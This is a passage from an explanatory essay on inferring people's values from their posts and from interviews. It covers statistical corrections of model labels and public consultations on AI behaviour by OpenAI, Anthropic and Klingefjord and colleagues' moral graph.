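The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including how they would answer any question. It therefore applies to interviews too, because answers are a form of behaviour. An interviewer can infer what someone wants from their answers only by assuming something about how honestly people answer.

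### What readers already assume

People nevertheless judge each other's wants every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, and hope that a few modest ones would be enough to infer the rest from data. They do not give a list. For someone reading residents' posts, plausible candidates are:

- What people write depends on what they want.
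- People mostly mean what they say, unless they have something to gain by pretending.
- They usually try to get what they want, and their mistakes are of familiar kinds, such as exaggerating when angry.
- Being stranded, hurt or humiliated is normally unwelcome.

The first assumption rules out the third row of the table, and the second makes the second row very unlikely. Few people would dispute either assumption, so the theorem is less discouraging in practice than it seems. But it is still hard to tell what people want when they gain by pretending, as the press officer and the residents of Kuran's company town do.

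Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens could beat, but Bob is betting as if he had them. She calls his bet, and either of two opposite wants would explain why. She may want to win his money, and trust the odds that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to lose, because she likes Bob and hopes to flatter him, and take his confident manner as a sign that he does have them.

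Her friends could probably find out which is true by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but they would have to assume that she wants roughly the same thing in both games. Likewise, a reader who compares a resident's public posts with their private messages has to assume which are more candid.

The assumptions differ somewhat from person to person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. One analyst may think a furious post at 3 a.m. shows what the resident cares about, while another blames tiredness. They will infer different values from the same words, so each should state their assumption and, where possible, ask the resident.

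### Correcting machine labels with a small sample

Part of the gap between text and wants is ordinary measurement error, which researchers can correct without any theory of sincerity. Suppose that a language model labels 10,000 posts and finds that 5,200 of them, or 52 per cent, support the night bus. A researcher then picks 400 posts at random and has people label them carefully. In this sample, the model missed 40 supportive posts and wrongly counted 8 others as supportive. Its count is therefore 32 too low, which is 8 per cent of the sample. The corrected estimate is

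model's share in all posts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample = 0.52 + 0.08 = 0.60

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this correction. So does design-based supervised learning, in which the researcher sets each post's chance of being sampled in advance and weights the errors accordingly. Here the chance is 400 in 10,000, so each error in the sample represents 25 errors in the full set. The 32 missing posts therefore represent 800, and the corrected count is 6,000.

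The random error in this estimate is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the 400 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the model would take about 800 human labels. Unlike reversing the formula for how errors shrink group differences, this method does not divide by a number that may be close to zero.

The correction is worthwhile only if the model is fairly accurate. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of the town supported the bus, and tone correctly classified only 60 per cent of supporters and the same share of opponents. Correcting the tone scores with 400 human labels would still remove the bias, but the random error would be 2.7 points. Using the human labels alone would reduce it to 1.5 points.

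*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested design-based supervised learning on 18 classification tasks. The bias was low, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The method corrects group estimates but not the labels of individual posts, and it depends on accurate human labels. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the case where the human labels also contain errors.

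Neither method can correct for measuring the wrong thing. Human labels for tone give an accurate estimate of tone, and labels for the values in a post give an estimate of the values expressed there. To estimate the values residents hold, the researcher needs answers from the residents.

Suppose, then, that the researcher interviews 400 randomly chosen residents about how much they value security, and a program scores everyone's posts for the same value. If the two measures correlate at r, and the researcher gives the text scores the best possible weight, the combination is as precise as

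400 / (1 − r²)

interviews on their own. With r = 0.9, that is about 2,100 interviews, so the text is extremely useful. With r = 0.16, the highest correlation that Ponizovskiy and colleagues found between Facebook updates and a values survey, it is about 410. Scoring every post in town would then be worth ten more interviews.

### What AI companies have asked the public

Companies that build language models have recently begun to ask people directly how the models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on which views might differ. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

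OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having a language model read the Spec and rank the same answers. People agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns, drafted new rules and kept those that brought the Spec closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the rules. The researcher noticed something the automated method had missed, that people wanted models to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical.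 It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

A ranking also doesn't show why someone preferred an answer. To find out, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used another part of the same study. Participants ranked the answers, then rated six ready-made criteria for judging them from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Language models removed unclear and irrelevant entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria across 986 prompts.

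An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total any answer could get. Each criterion's weight is

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

This formula favours the ready-made criteria. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate 6 on average gets a weight of 12, while a criterion that a participant writes and rates 6 gets a weight of only 6, because nobody else saw it.

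Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 participants. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75 per cent of pairs in the right order. The scores are therefore more useful for describing a group than for predicting what one person will want.

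The researchers also produced a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, which removes much of the disagreement. For example, one prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The criteria on the short list include keeping a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many parents would not consider that affirmation neutral.

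Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used open-ended interviews instead. It first tested an AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, arguing that it needed to ask people directly how they felt about AI and what role they wanted it to have. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, it then invited everyone with a Claude account, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part during one week in December 2025.

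The interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and how it might develop in ways that went against their values. Its follow-up questions changed some of the answers. For example, people who first said they wanted help with email sometimes turned out to want more time with their families. Claude then assigned each person one main wish and any number of concerns, and rated their overall sentiment towards AI from 1 to 7.

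This lets us compare a sentiment score with what people said they wanted. North America and East Asia had the same share of people with negative sentiment, 34.5 per cent. But North Americans were more worried about governance, the laws and oversight that apply to AI (18 per cent against 12), while East Asians more often wanted AI to help them change as people and become financially independent. People also combined hopes and fears, which one overall score cannot express. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

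Anthropic says that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and that they supported work it was already doing and raised new questions. The results are therefore one influence among many, as OpenAI's were. OpenAI said in 2026 that it was continuing to invest in collective alignment.

Consulting people doesn't settle who decides what to do with their answers. Anthropic has also surveyed 52,000 Americans about their hopes and concerns, and reports that only 15 per cent said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

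### Why rankings and statements leave too much out

Even an accurate ranking is an incomplete description of what someone wants. Two residents might both rank the night bus above cheaper daytime tickets, one because her sister works nights at the hospital and the other because he owns a bar that needs late customers. If the council offers hospital staff free taxis, the first resident may no longer need the bus but the second still will, and the council could not predict this difference from their identical rankings.

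In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and others made a more general case against designing AI systems to maximise anyone's preferences. They argued that people form preferences from their values, often on the spot, and that some values are hard to compare on a single scale. They concluded that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would agree on.

Written statements have the opposite weakness, since they can give reasons but are often vague. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists statements that members of the public supported in an earlier consultation on rules for a language model, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". Two people can vote for the first while disagreeing about almost everything a model should do. Even "honesty" may mean matching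 claims to the evidence, making sure others don't misunderstand, or speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "thick" models of value, which would have more structure than a ranking or free text. Such a model would separate lasting values from passing wants and represent how a person's choices depend on the people and institutions around them.

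The simpler formats have some advantages. A ranking makes people choose between low taxes and more buses, when they could approve of both in a list of statements. A capable language model can also interpret a vague statement in context. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that telling a model to be "good" or "wise" could work, because the model may be able to identify what good behaviour requires in each situation. They object that nobody could then check which values the model was applying, or whether those values were better than average.

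### Value cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues propose a more structured format. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open, which is only a practical criterion, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, which expresses a value.

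They tested their method on 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation:

1. Each participant chose a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked what they would pay attention to in answering. If they replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made or people they admired.
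3. The chatbot summarised the answers on a value card, a short list of things to look for when choosing. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three and judged whether the person in each had become wiser.

The researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that kind of situation if most participants agreed that the change was wiser. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. If one person judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, then D gains from both judgements, although nobody compared D with B.

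An interview with the night-bus resident might turn "bring back the bus" into a card about looking for people who would be left without a way home. The council could then see that a shared taxi might do just as well, which it could not learn from the anger in the original post. The interview also lets the resident say which concerns they endorse on reflection.

About 97 per cent of participants completed a value card, 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value had a fair place in the graph. Three-quarters said they gained respect for other participants. People who began with ideological slogans were as likely as others to say that their card expressed what they cared about.

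These figures are good evidence that participants accepted the result, but weaker evidence that the cards were accurate. A fluent summary can be flattering, and people may adopt a description they would not have written themselves. Researchers could check this by interviewing the same people a month later with a different chatbot, then asking them to pick out their own card from several similar ones.

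Klingefjord and colleagues also found that PageRank could give more prominence to the views of people with relevant experience. Sixty participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value they described most often, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the ranking as more judgements came in, whereas it fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is promising, but only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22 per cent) produced that value.

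The graph leaves some conflicts unresolved. In about 4 per cent of cases, the researchers made no recommendation between two values. They also expect the method to fail where one side can gain only if the other loses. If residents agree that the night bus and the schools both matter, a moral graph may help them find a solution that serves both, but somebody still has to decide which residents go without if the council can afford only one.

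### The costs of asking

At a median of 15 minutes each, 500 interviews take about 125 hours of people's time, while a program can score a million posts without taking up anyone's time. AI interviewers have made interviewing easy, so the harder problem now is getting the right people to take part.

Collecting more interviews, like collecting more online posts, does not make a sample representative. Anthropic's participants were all Claude users who had chosen to be interviewed. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The 500 Americans are a better guide to what people in their own country want, but may be a poor guide to what people want in Nigeria or China.

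The people and programs that run a consultation can also influence its answers:

| Consultation | People | What could have shaped the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans | GPT-4 wrote the cards and the stories |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI chose the prompts, and language models wrote the answers to rank |
| Hitzig and colleagues | Mostly the same people | Participants saw ready-made criteria alongside the space for their own |
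| Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users | The interviewer asked about hopes before fears |

The stories in the moral graph study are the clearest example. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. The graph contained only one small loop, in which participants' judgements led from one value back to itself. So few loops could mean that Americans largely agree about which values are wiser, but could also result if GPT-4 tended to write the stories in one direction and participants found most of them persuasive.

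A researcher could separate these possibilities by reversing the stories. Half the participants would read about someone who moves from "keep the streets quiet" to "get everyone home safely", and half about someone who moves in the opposite direction. If most people in both groups said the person had become wiser, the agreement would have come from the storytelling.
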